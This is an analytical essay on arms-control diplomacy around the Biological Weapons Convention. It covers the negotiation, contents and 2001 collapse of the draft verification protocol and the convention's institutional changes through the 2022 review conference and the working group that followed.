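The most doubtful assumption is that a majority decision would bind the objector, since an outvoted state can stay outside a new CCW protocol or BWC amendment. Nobody has to force that state to comply, so Maggi and Morelli's main argument for unanimity does not apply directly. An extension of their model covers actions that can work without every member. If members place too little value on future cooperation to sustain majority rule, the best arrangement lets a "coalition of the willing" go ahead once it is large enough to be worthwhile, while those who voted no stay out. The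 extension assumes that outsiders get little of the benefit. If they got a lot, some supporters would be tempted to stay out too.

Without A's veto, B, C, D and E in the five-state example could adopt a protocol at 8 and leave A at 0. How much they would gain depends on why they wanted A to join. If A is the only state building the weapon, a ban without A would achieve little. If the four mainly want to inspect one another's laboratories, a protocol without A would give them most of what they want.

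One reason a state might block the adoption of a treaty it need not join is that the treaty could still put pressure on it. Ebo and Prizeman describe the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as the culmination of efforts to press nuclear-armed states to disarm, though none of those states took part in the negotiations.

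## What would the 2001 protocol on biological weapons have required?

The 2001 draft protocol would have required BWC members that joined it to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories every year, admit international staff for short visits, and accept an investigation if enough other members backed one. The Ad Hoc Group negotiated the draft by consensus, but the organisation the protocol would have created could have taken its most contentious decisions by vote.

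### How members arrived at a draft

At the 1991 review conference, the United States refused to open negotiations on verification, and members settled for a technical study. A group of government experts called VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 to examine possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites. Rosenberg's *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, based on her June 2001 testimony to the US House of Representatives, describes the group's report as positive. By the time the experts reported, some members were also known to have been running secret weapons programmes. Rissanen's *Pressure Mounts at Protocol Negotiations* (2001) lists this among the reasons members agreed to negotiate.

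A special conference created the Ad Hoc Group in September 1994 and asked it to consider four subjects: definitions and criteria, confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and peaceful cooperation under Article X. Under the mandate, compliance measures should be reliable and apply to "all relevant facilities and activities", but also be "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). A government could therefore cite the mandate to argue for either strict or weak inspections.

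According to Tucker, the group spent its first two years mostly on theory. In July 1997 it began work on a single draft, the "rolling text", which its chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had cut and pasted from working papers. Delegates put square brackets around any words they had not all accepted. The discussion papers in the United Nations' *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) already used these brackets. In one clause on biodefence programmes, "detailed" and "brief" appear side by side in separate brackets, because delegates had not agreed which kind of description governments should submit.

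By September 1997 the rolling text ran to 253 pages, and the number of brackets was growing as fast as the text. In 2000 Tóth still spoke hopefully of "islands of controversy in a sea of clean text" (Brugger 2000, *Official BWC Ad Hoc Group Continues Work Without Substantial Progress*). But about 1,400 brackets remained early the next year. Delegates removed some three dozen at their February 2001 session, and at that rate they would have needed nearly forty more sessions. They were supposed to finish by the review conference, which left them seven weeks of talks.

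Tóth thought the talks had stalled because the issues were so closely connected that delegates could not settle them one at a time. He had been circulating proposals for parts of the protocol, which he called "building blocks". South Africa and the European Union asked him for a complete text, while Iran warned that a complete text might prompt governments to propose rival drafts. On 30 March 2001, Tóth issued a 210-page composite text that kept the agreed parts of the rolling text and offered compromises for the rest. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that Tóth meant it to make "all delegations unhappy", as a sign that everyone had given something up.

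### What governments would have declared

The protocol would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons with about 250 staff. All members would have met at a yearly conference, and a technical secretariat under a director-general would have handled declarations and visits. An Executive Council of 51 states, elected for two years with a fixed number of seats for each region, would have decided disputed cases. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes the system in detail.

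Within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, members would have had to describe any offensive programmes they had run between 1946 and the date they became bound by the BWC, and any defensive programmes from the ten years before the protocol took effect. Every April after that, they would have reported on current biodefence work and on several types of civilian site. These included all laboratories with the highest level of biological containment, certain vaccine plants, and places that did specified kinds of work with listed microbes and toxins. A laboratory at the next-highest level of containment would have had to be declared only if it was larger than 100 square metres and either made products such as vaccines or genetically modified a listed agent.

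A government would have had to declare biodefence laboratories with more than 15 staff working on subjects such as virulence or the spread of microbes through the air. If it had fewer than ten such laboratories, it could declare only the largest, as long as they made up 80% of the total effort. If no laboratory met these criteria, it had to declare those with more than two staff doing experimental work. A country with a large programme could therefore leave a ten-person laboratory undeclared, while a small country had to declare one with three people. Rissanen notes fears that the rule would treat countries unequally.

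These declarations would have covered far fewer sites than declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) cites estimates of tens of facilities in a typical European country, whereas Britain had declared more than 550 chemical plants.

The draft also had penalties for failing to submit declarations on time, which the BWC's voluntary data exchanges lack. A government whose annual declaration was six months late would lose access to other governments' declarations. The Executive Council could add other penalties, and more would apply automatically after a year. Penalties could include losing a seat on the council or a vote in the conference.

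### Visits

The organisation could have made up to 120 visits a year, of three kinds. Between half and three-quarters would have been "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. Governments could also have requested assistance visits, for example to get help with their declarations. Clarification visits would have dealt with doubts about a particular declaration.

There would have been between 60 and 90 random visits a year. No country would have received more than seven a year, and no site more than three in five years. Every country that declared a site would have received at least two visits in five years, and its chances of more would have depended on how many sites it had declared. If all 143 countries that belonged to the BWC in 2001 had joined the protocol and declared a site, these guaranteed visits would have taken up about 57 of the yearly total. Because of the limit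 of seven visits a year, a country with 50 eligible sites could have expected a visit to any given site about once in seven years at most.

A random visit would have been a limited check. The host country would get 14 days' notice of the site and the team's arrival. The team could have no more than four people, could take no samples, and would see only as much of the site as the host allowed. It could bring instant cameras, but only the host could operate them. Plants making antibiotics and many other drugs would be exempt until at least the protocol's first review conference.

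Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, argued that even limited visits would deter cheating. She drew on the reasoning of Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, that a government would prefer to hide a weapons programme in a legitimate factory, where its equipment and materials have an innocent explanation. Random visits would make that riskier. If the government moved the work to a secret site, it would lose this cover, and failing to declare the site could itself be a violation. The United States and Japan had argued in the earlier talks that a competent violator could use a declared plant without inspectors noticing.

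That objection is strong against any single visit, since four people with two weeks' notice would probably not catch a careful violator. But a visit would still give inspectors more information to compare with declarations and other evidence. Pearson and colleagues compare verification to a jigsaw, in which inspectors do not need every piece as long as the pieces they have come from the same picture. The draft weakened this benefit, however, because according to Rissanen the visiting team might not be allowed to mention in its report that the host had refused access or information.

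### Votes on investigations

A member that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation. Field investigations would cover an area affected by the alleged use of biological weapons or a suspicious disease outbreak, while facility investigations would examine a particular site. Delegates had argued for years over two systems for starting investigations, and Tóth used both. Many Western governments wanted a "red light" system, in which an investigation goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while many developing countries wanted a "green light" system, which requires a vote in favour.

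| Request | Vote required | Votes if all 51 members take part |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use on the requesting state's territory | Three-quarters to stop it | 39 |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Simple majority to stop it | 26 |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Two-thirds to stop it | 34 |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Simple majority to start it | 26 |
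| Facility investigation | Simple majority to start it | 26 |

The council would count only members present and voting, so abstentions would lower these numbers. If 21 members abstained, 16 votes would be enough to start a facility investigation.

Under these rules, no single government could have stopped an investigation. Investigating an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have required at most 26 votes, and Moscow would not have had the veto it holds in the Security Council. States requesting an investigation would still have needed evidence beyond press reports.

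A field team could have up to 30 people and stay for 30 days. It could investigate up to 1,000 square kilometres for a human outbreak, or 7,500 for an outbreak among animals or plants, and could double the area only if the host country agreed.

### One suspected plant

Suppose country A declares a vaccine plant, and country B suspects that the declaration omits a hall of large fermenters. B asks for clarification, and A has 30 days to answer in writing. If the answer doesn't satisfy B, the two countries meet. A may invite the organisation to visit at any time, and if A doesn't, the director-general can suggest it. After another 21 days without an invitation, the case goes to the Executive Council, which can order a visit by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. A and B can both take part in the decision.

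A would then get seven days' notice. If A had used all the time available, at least 58 days would have passed since B's request, not counting the meetings and the council's deliberations. The restrictions that protected hosts during random visits would also apply, so A could limit what the visitors saw of the hall.

If A had not declared the plant at all, it could also have slowed the process by choosing to answer B through ordinary consultations instead of the procedure that might end in a compulsory visit.

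B could also request a facility investigation, although the draft urged members to consult each other first where possible. The director-general would check that the request contained the required information, and the council would vote on it. B would need at most 26 votes, fewer than the 34 it could need for a compulsory clarification visit. Governments might still be more reluctant to vote for an investigation, because doing so comes close to accusing A of breaking the treaty.

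If the vote succeeded, A would learn of the investigation at least 12 hours before the team reached the country and would have to let the team into the plant within 108 hours (four and a half days) of that notice. Tucker estimated that a 50-litre fermenter could produce enough anthrax for a deadly arsenal within weeks, so some of the evidence might be small enough to move or clean up before the team got in.

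The team could have up to 25 people and stay for 84 hours. It would negotiate access with A, but A would make the final decision. A could cover sensitive equipment, limit the time the team spent in a room, keep it out of particularly sensitive areas unrelated to the investigation, and refuse to let it take samples. In return, A would have to make "every reasonable and feasible effort" to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Rosenberg argued that the other members would learn something from a refusal, which is true, but they would not learn whether A was hiding a weapon or a trade secret.

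The council would then consider the team's report. It could suspend B's right to request investigations if it concluded that B had abused the procedure. If A did not resolve the concerns, the conference could suspend some of A's rights and, in a serious case, recommend collective penalties. Members could also take the case to the Security Council.

### What Tóth left out

Every group had demands that Tóth did not meet, and the widest gap was over exports. China, Iran and several other developing countries wanted the protocol to set up a common system of export controls. China also wanted an end to separate arrangements such as the Australia Group, about thirty mostly Western countries that informally coordinate their controls. In November 2000 Iran and eight co-sponsors had proposed a panel that could rule on refused sales.

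Tóth included neither the common system nor the panel. Member countries would have had to report on their export laws and on their total yearly exports of four types of equipment, including certain fermenters and aerosol chambers. The protocol would have created a 57-member committee on peaceful cooperation that could only make recommendations. Tóth told delegates that on exports they could have "half a loaf" or none. The European Union thought even these export provisions went too far, because the draft formally allowed countries to consult each other about transfers.

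The EU wanted the red-light system to apply to every investigation, along with larger search areas and a right to take samples out of the country for analysis. New Zealand, Norway and the Netherlands wanted random visits to test whether declarations were accurate. The draft set a weaker purpose for the visits, which was to increase confidence that declarations were consistent with a site's activities. Rosenberg attributed several of the weaker provisions, including the exemptions for smaller biodefence laboratories and drug plants, to earlier American demands. But the draft included random visits, which the United States had opposed altogether in 1998. It also allowed no reservations to its articles or annexes, although the United States had later wanted states to be able to exempt themselves from parts of the protocol.

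Russia had sought definitions of banned agents, but Tóth's draft repeated the wording of Article I instead. China had wanted declarations to go back to 1925, which would have covered Japan's wartime programme, but in the draft they went back only to 1946.

Countries also disagreed over which states had to ratify the protocol before it took effect. Iran proposed a list of 50 states with advanced biotechnology, all of which would have to join. China and Germany wanted to require ratification by Britain, Russia and the United States. Either rule would have given each named country a veto, as the nuclear test ban treaty does by requiring ratification by 44 particular states. Tóth instead required 65 ratifications, with a minimum from each of six regions, such as seven from Africa and nine from the Western group. No single government could have kept the protocol from entering into force once it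 was open for signature.

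## Why did the biological weapons protocol fail?

The negotiations ended because the United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and the other governments decided not to finish it without the Americans. People who took part still disagree about whether the draft would have survived if the United States had not rejected it. Russia, China, Iran and several others also had serious objections, but after the American decision they never had to choose between accepting the text and blocking it.

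### The last session

The Ad Hoc Group began a four-week session on 23 July 2001, its last scheduled before the review conference in November. About 55 of the BWC's 143 members took an active part. By the third day, about 50 of them had accepted Tibor Tóth's composite text as the basis for a final agreement, as Rissanen reported in *A Turning Point to Nowhere* (2001).

Some of this support was unexpected. Iran had joined a call in May to return to the bracketed rolling text, but now said it was ready to discuss Tóth's version. Cuba offered to negotiate on it. India had never commented on the text, but now said that governments could fix the remaining problems within its framework. Accepting the text as a basis for negotiation did not mean accepting its contents, and Tóth listed six subjects that still needed work, including definitions, investigations and the conditions for entry into force.

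On the third day, Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States could not support the text "even with changes", because many of its faults lay in the approach itself. He promised "other ideas and different approaches" but did not describe any. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that at a press conference that day he mentioned codes of ethics, better responses to disease outbreaks and a stronger Australia Group. These measures would not have given inspectors access to laboratories.

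Most delegations reacted mildly. Press reports had led them to expect a rejection, though not such a complete one. Rissanen suggests that some governments were also glad to draw attention away from their own doubts about the text.

### The American case and the replies to it

In the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued mainly that visits would reach too few of the relevant sites. Thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, did work relevant to the BWC, and the list kept changing. Governments would have declared only a few of these sites, and random visits would have reached only some of those, a problem Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". He added that most visits would have taken place in the countries least likely to be making weapons. He said tougher inspections would not help, because American officials had concluded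 that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce reliable information.

Mahley thought the risks, by contrast, were real. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme and so had the most secrets to lose. Visitors to a drug company might work out its market from the size of its equipment, or its production methods from the layout of the plant. If the company hid sensitive items from view, as the draft allowed, it might look guilty. He also doubted that the Senate would approve the protocol, and he objected to other delegations' demands on export controls, definitions and outbreak investigations.

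Within three weeks, three academics on a University of Bradford project answered Mahley's speech almost line by line. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) argued that he should have compared the protocol with the BWC as it stood, without any verification. They also said the draft deliberately covered only the most relevant sites, which national surveys put at 30 to 50 in Canada and 40 in Italy.

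This is a good answer to the claim that the protocol would add nothing, but it does not deal with a government that makes weapons at an undeclared site. Pearson and colleagues accept that a state planning to do so would probably not join the protocol. If so, most visits would indeed have gone to countries with nothing to hide. They did not see this as a serious defect, because they thought the protocol was meant to build confidence among its members and discourage them from cheating later.

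The two sides were therefore judging the draft by different standards. The United States wanted inspections to have at least a 50% chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons, according to *An Impractical Protocol* by Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories and a US delegate until 1999. He says that no other country ever discussed this standard in detail. The draft would almost certainly have failed it, but its drafters had not been trying to meet it. As Tucker points out, the United States itself had insisted on keeping the word "verification" out of the negotiations, and several delegations resented the word's sudden return in Mahley's speech.

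Pearson and colleagues are most persuasive on commercial secrets. The United States would have received at most seven random visits a year, while the Food and Drug Administration carried out about 22,000 inspections. In September 2000, Mahley told a congressional subcommittee that the country had lost no sensitive information through chemical weapons inspections, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection for biological sites before a protocol took effect. Less than a year later, he called the risk unacceptable.

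They found other inconsistencies too. In 1994 Mahley had supported a protocol whose measures would all be "mandatory and legally binding", and in 1998 the United States had joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. In 2001 he criticised attempts to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks, although that February his own delegation had proposed keeping investigators outside buildings and letting the host country refuse to hand over samples. His complaints about export controls and definitions concerned demands that Tóth had left out, but some delegations were still making those demands, so Mahley had some reason to worry about the final text.

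Biodefence may have mattered more than the speech suggested. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed secret American projects to build a small germ factory from commercial equipment, to build and test a Soviet-designed germ bomb, and to create a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials told the newspaper that the need for secrecy was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol, as Pearson noted in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). The Defense Department said it wanted the anthrax strain to test its vaccine, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. Pearson thought that declaring the projects would have worried other countries less than reading about them in the press. A government might still fear that foreign inspectors would take such projects, especially the germ bomb, as evidence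 of a weapons programme even if their purpose was defensive.

### What trial visits found

Both sides had some practical evidence. Between 1994 and 1996 the United States ran mock inspections at vaccine plants, university and medical school laboratories, and its own biodefence sites. Zelicoff describes a careful design in which the organisers chose inspectors who did not know the site or anyone who worked there, and gave each team the skills a real one would need, from industrial microbiology to interpreting. The teams tried several kinds of inspection, including general transparency visits, checks on declarations, and investigations of alleged production or use of weapons.

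Only the investigations of alleged use were reliable enough to confirm or rule out a violation. Routine visits left inspectors less confident in lawful sites than they had been before. Zelicoff gives three reasons. Vaccine plants look much like weapons plants. Laboratories rarely keep central records of their organisms and toxins, so honest declarations contain errors that look like deception. Working practices also differ so much between sites that inspectors have no clear idea of what is normal.

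Other governments reported eleven practice visits to the Ad Hoc Group between 1996 and 2000. Most took place at vaccine, drug or other industrial plants, including one in Iran. Two took place at biodefence facilities in Spain and Australia. Pearson and colleagues say these visits showed there was "minimal risk" to commercial or national security information.

| | American mock inspections | Other states' practice visits |
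|---|---|---|
| Period | 1994–1996 | Reported 1996–2000 |
| Sites | Vaccine plants, academic laboratories, biodefence sites | Nine vaccine, drug or other industrial sites, two biodefence sites |
| Participants | Specialist teams unfamiliar with the site | Observers from other countries at several visits |
| Main question | Can inspectors judge whether a site is complying? | Can a visit protect the host's secrets? |
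| Result | Routine visits reduced confidence in lawful sites | Little risk to sensitive information |

Both sets of results could be right despite appearing to conflict, because they mostly bear on different questions. The practice visits are evidence against Mahley's claim about trade secrets, while the mock inspections support his claim that visits would reveal little. A visit that lets the host hide whatever is sensitive will protect the host's secrets partly because the visitors learn so little.

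The American trials are limited evidence against the 2001 draft. The inspections took place before the Ad Hoc Group had a draft to test, so they could not show how visits would work alongside the protocol's declarations and clarification procedures. The sites Zelicoff lists were lawful, so the trials could show how often inspectors would wrongly suspect such sites, but not how well visits would deter a government from hiding weapons work in a declared factory. He does not say how many inspections there were. By his account, one member of the National Security Council staff blocked the study's release until late in the talks, which left other governments little time to examine it.

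Zelicoff also cites Iraq, where UN inspectors could go anywhere without notice and still struggled to uncover the full biological weapons programme. Teams making visits under the protocol would have had far weaker powers. Iraq is less useful for judging deterrence, because its government already had a programme to hide when the inspectors arrived.

### The other objectors

In 1995, Russia asked for definitions of more than a dozen of the BWC's terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". Ward (2004) reports in *The BWC Protocol* that a Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, so he knew the talks well but was not a neutral witness.

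Russia also proposed threshold quantities for dangerous agents, below which a country would be presumed innocent. Zelicoff thought this absurd for living organisms, because a small culture can grow into a large one within days. Ward suspected that Russia was trying to protect a continuing weapons programme. Russia at first wanted investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto, and later proposed excluding evidence from defectors. In spring 2001, with China's support, it asked Tóth to drop investigations of suspicious outbreaks altogether, which would have ruled out an inquiry into an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk.

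Iran, China, India and Pakistan led the campaign against Western export controls. Their proposed panel on refused sales alarmed Western governments because, by Ward's account, an exporter would have had to prove that the buyer was breaking the BWC, and could often do so only by revealing secret intelligence. The four countries also wanted compulsory consultations before any investigation. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds, which any suspected country could have used to avoid one.

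The wider Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, wanted the protocol to bring practical help. In 1999 it proposed cutting the number of random visits whenever requests for assistance visits exceeded the planned number, so a year with enough requests could have had no random visits. A country with no weapons programme and a serious disease problem could reasonably put laboratories and training first, though Ward took the proposal as a sign that many of these governments cared little about biological weapons.

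The Western Group, which included the United States, its European allies, Japan, Canada and Australia, could not agree on a response. Most of its members, led by Britain, Germany and Sweden, wanted a system modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, with broad declarations and visits to check them. Washington was split between a camp that shared this view and one that wanted a much smaller protocol built around investigations of specific suspicions. Ward describes a five-year struggle in which American policy slowly moved towards accepting random visits, but only to improve openness, not to confirm declarations.

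This dispute weakened the group's bargaining position against Russia and Iran. Ward and Zelicoff both blame a lack of American leadership, and Zelicoff adds that senior officials under President Clinton gave the talks little attention. Their view fits Pearson and colleagues' count of working papers, in which the United States submitted 16 of more than 450, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa.

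### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Ward argues that the protocol was doomed from 1994, when governments agreed on the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. To get consensus, Western countries let the mandate refer to definitions, which Russia wanted, and to peaceful cooperation, which developing countries wanted. Each side could then refuse any protocol that left out its part of the bargain. Tóth's text left out most of what Russia and Iran wanted, so in Ward's view they would have blocked it. Western governments could then have made concessions that damaged the BWC or walked away, and the effort would have failed either way.

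There is good evidence that the draft was in trouble. On 4 May 2001, countries including China, Pakistan and Iran declared that "wide differences" remained on definitions, visits, voting on investigations, exports and several other subjects. In his history of the talks, Jez Littlewood, who worked for their secretariat, counts 28 countries that asked for 87 changes to the text. According to Tucker's review, some of these changes contradicted each other, and some countries threatened to block consensus unless they got their way. Even Australia, which regretted the American decision, told the negotiating group that its prospects depended on "much more" than the United States.

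But Ward's account relies on positions from the spring and does not discuss the speeches of late July. Iran claimed that a consensus had been forming for the first time on using Tóth's text to reach a final agreement. India wanted "limited adjustments and not large-scale revisions". Governments often hold out until the last weeks of a negotiation. Ward notes that China and some developing countries challenged the chairmen's texts for the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties and won concessions, and that those texts then largely became the final treaties. But he thinks the dissatisfaction in 2001 was much greater.

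It is hard to know how much real support the July speeches showed. Rissanen reports a suspicion among delegates that some governments had hurried to support the text to "score cheap points" before the Americans rejected it. A government that expects someone else to block an agreement can promise to support it without expecting to have to keep the promise. Iran's shift also had limits, because in the same days it asked for the removal of every reference to commercial secrets, a demand Western countries could hardly accept. But the demands of May are weak evidence too, since a government loses little by asking for more before the final bargaining. Neither set of statements shows what Iran would have done in November if the United States had supported the text.

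Littlewood holds the United States mainly responsible but says the protocol was not "a done deal waiting for U.S. approval". He believes China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia privately welcomed the American rejection because none of them wanted intrusive inspections. According to Tucker's review, they could not have blocked the protocol if Washington had supported it. The consensus rules would have allowed any of them to block it, so this must be a judgement about political pressure. The events of 1994 give that judgement some support. A change in American policy left China, India, Iran and Russia isolated, and they let negotiations begin. But agreeing to talks is much easier than agreeing to inspections, and Russia had survived isolation before.

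It is also unclear whether a different American government would have accepted the draft. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion as its successor. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's National Security Council, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. The Senate might still have refused to ratify it, and Zelicoff was sure it would have.

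Agreement by November 2001 was far from certain, and a deal might have required a weaker text or another year of talks. But no other country had rejected the text outright, and negotiations were still progressing when Mahley spoke. The American decision ended them, so there is no way to confirm Ward's view that they would "inevitably" have failed.

### Why the others did not go on alone

By the end of the session's second week, the remaining governments had decided not to "do a Kyoto", which meant completing the agreement without the United States, as other countries were doing with the Kyoto Protocol. Rissanen reports their reasons, many of which she learned from private discussions. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so a protocol that did not cover it seemed pointless to many. Some diplomats also expected China, Russia and others to stay out if the Americans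 did, which would have left the countries that liked the protocol to inspect each other.

Governments from opposing camps wanted the United States to join the protocol. Japan called American participation "imperative", and Iran said an effective protocol needed every country with advanced biotechnology. The European Union wanted an agreement "involving all concerned States".

Pearson and colleagues thought this was a mistake. They urged the fifty or so supporters to take the text to the UN General Assembly and open it for signature. The protocol needed 65 ratifications, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had taken four years to reach the same number, so supporters would have had time to persuade Washington. They also warned that if governments set the text aside, its compromises would no longer hold when they returned to it.

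The plan was feasible but not easy. Even if all fifty supporters had ratified, they would have needed at least fifteen more countries and would have had to meet the regional minimums. Some of the fifty had endorsed the text only as a basis for negotiation. According to Pearson's report on the session, many governments had also not decided whether they would prefer a protocol without the United States or no protocol at all, and delegates had trouble getting new instructions during the August holidays.

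Another option did not require leaving the Ad Hoc Group. Sims, writing in the same journal issue as Pearson, hoped that the United States might eventually stand aside and record its disagreement in a footnote, as Greece and Denmark had done in NATO in the early 1980s. Instead, the United States opposed the text in July 2001.

The consensus rule therefore explains why the group could not adopt the protocol, but not why its supporters gave up. They had other ways to adopt it, but decided that a protocol without the United States would be worth too little. If Cuba had been the only objector, neither the size of its industry nor the likely effect of its absence on China and Russia would have given them a reason to stop. Underdal's point that only an indispensable state has a real veto fits this case well, although the United States was indispensable partly because the others believed it was.

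The consensus rule still affected the outcome. During six years of talks, it let each objector demand concessions, which weakened the draft and gave supporters less reason to defend it. It also let Russia, China and Iran avoid a recorded decision in July. A vote would have shown how many governments really wanted the protocol, and supporters would probably have had to count their votes and plan for an American refusal beforehand.

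### No agreement on a report

The group spent its last two weeks drafting a report. Delegates agreed on most of it, including a paragraph with the wording that the 1994 mandate "remains in force". The United States had tried to remove any mention of the mandate but did not block the paragraph. Delegates still disagreed over how to describe what had happened on 25 July.

Cuba and Iran wanted the report to name the United States. Chile, Mexico and Brazil suggested "one delegation", which Cuba and Iran seemed willing to accept, but the Americans had already said they would block even that. Western countries then offered to drop the paragraph on the session, but the Non-Aligned Movement refused and proposed attaching every country's statement to the report instead. The Western Group rejected this to avoid setting a precedent. Finally, Tóth suggested a report containing only the paragraph on the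 mandate. The Western Group agreed, but several non-aligned countries said it was not enough, and he closed the session in the early hours of 18 August without a report.

Although a useful protocol had required American participation, under majority voting the group could have adopted a report of its meeting without the United States. The report would not have been binding, but it would have given the review conference in November an agreed statement that the mandate was still valid and that a binding agreement would strengthen the BWC.

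## What has changed in the Biological Weapons Convention since 2001?

Since 2001, BWC members have started meeting every year, set up a small support office and sent in more voluntary reports, but they have not added any legal obligations. A working group created in 2022 is preparing a larger package of measures for the review conference in 2027. Even if members adopt all of it, they will still have to negotiate binding verification.

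### How the protocol talks ended

The Fifth Review Conference opened in November 2001, three months after the Ad Hoc Group broke up without a report. In the first week, the American delegation said it would not support continuing the group in any form (Rissanen, *Calm After the Storm*, 2001). Most other governments thought the group's mandate was still valid. Russia wanted the group to meet again in the first half of 2002, and Iran estimated that members could finish a protocol within a year. China, Cuba and Pakistan were also eager to resume, although in May they and Iran had resisted using Tóth's composite text. *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in the Doldrums* (Sims, 2003) argues that their outrage at the United States helped hide how little they liked the protocol.

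Members had agreed on at least three-quarters of a final declaration by 7 December, the last day, when the United States proposed ending both the group and its mandate. They adjourned until the following November. In September 2002, American officials told their Western allies that the reconvened conference should set a date for the next review conference and do nothing else, which would have left members with no meetings until 2006. The United States softened its position by the end of the month, and Tóth, now president of the conference, offered members a modest, take-it-or-leave-it work programme. They adopted it on 15 November 2002 and abandoned the declaration.

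The programme ran from 2003 to 2005, with three weeks of meetings a year. The meetings covered five topics from a list that President George W. Bush had published in November 2001. Delegates could not vote or negotiate binding texts. American proposals at the time included making it a crime for individuals to work on biological weapons and restricting access to dangerous pathogens. Governments could do both through their own laws.

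The United States wanted to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, but members never formally did so. This has made little practical difference, because they have not reconvened the group.

Sims blamed the other governments for putting up "no effective resistance". He warned that after failing to outvote the United States, they would find it harder to outvote anyone else, and that other countries would take advantage. Iran and Russia have since blocked several proposals without facing a vote. But both could already block proposals before 2002, so the precedent probably explains only part of their success.

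### Meetings, an office and voluntary reports

In 2006 members created the Implementation Support Unit, a small office within the UN's disarmament department in Geneva. According to Lentzos's *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, its tasks include supporting meetings, encouraging more states to join the BWC and handling the exchange of confidence-building data. In 2003 Sims had thought a UN office of this kind was feasible but politically a long way off. In 2011 members added a database to match requests for peaceful cooperation with offers of help, though several delegations think countries use it too little.

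The meetings between review conferences have produced few decisions. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a work programme and left it to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. In 2022 members recorded that they had reached no consensus on that programme's results. Since then, Russia's objections to outside observers have kept the annual meetings from discussing anything of substance.

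The support unit has four staff, up from three before 2023, whereas the organisation planned in 2001 would have had about 250. The BWC's annual budget has risen from $1.8 million in 2022 to just over $2.1 million. In 2021 almost two-thirds of members paid less than $1,000 each, and 54 paid less than $100, according to Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*.

Voluntary reporting has improved more. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 members (62%) had submitted that year's confidence-building forms, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a collection of Guthrie's reports from that year's meetings. Participation set a record for the sixth year in a row. In the past, only about half of the members usually took part.

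The forms can build trust, but members did not design them for judging compliance. In August 2025 several delegations supported making the forms compulsory. This would strengthen the convention, although it would probably require an amendment or a protocol. It might not help the smallest states much, because their main obstacle, as Bhutan's delegate pointed out, is a lack of resources to compile the forms.

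### What members removed in 2022

The Ninth Review Conference met in November and December 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia had accused the United States of involvement in biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and it wanted the final document to call for further investigation. The United States and Ukraine denied the accusation.

The American delegation was more flexible than in 2001. It accepted a new body on peaceful cooperation, which the United States had previously opposed because it expected some countries to use the body to attack export controls. A year earlier, the United States had also proposed a process on compliance that could lead to discussions of verification.

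On 15 December, the day before the conference ended, members had a draft that would have let three new bodies start work at once. The conference president, Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, held private consultations until early the next morning. Around noon he asked whether members could accept the declaration reviewing the treaty. Delegates sat in silence for many minutes before Russia said it could not, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023).

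| Subject | Draft of 15 December | Final document |
|---|---|---|
| State of the treaty | 14 pages, including a review of each article | Nothing |
| Scientific advice | An advisory body | A decision to develop a mechanism |
| Peaceful cooperation | An advisory group, a database and a voluntary fund | A decision to develop a mechanism |
| Scientists' conduct | Encouragement to use the Tianjin guidelines, begun by China with American support | Nothing |
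| Voluntary reports | Ways to increase participation | Nothing |
| Strengthening the treaty | A working group | A working group |

Members also removed all references to gender and to COVID-19. Guthrie calls this "consensus by deletion" and says members combined it with "consensus by deferral" by leaving the hardest decisions to the working group. One objection was enough to remove a passage, though almost none of the deleted passages would have been binding.

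The working group survived, with 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. Members asked it to develop measures in seven areas, including compliance and verification, and its mandate allows for "possible legally-binding measures". *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (Guthrie, BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2023) describes the chance to discuss compliance again as perhaps the most significant step forward. Bencini later said the outcome was "as far as we could go". But the mandate did not commit any government to accept verification.

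### The working group's proposals

The group has spent much of its time designing three new bodies.

One proposed body would advise members on science. Every member could join a large review group, and up to 25 experts would sit on a smaller committee as individuals rather than as government representatives. Temporary groups could study particular subjects. Britain proposed a scientific panel at the November 2001 conference, so members have been considering the idea for 25 years.

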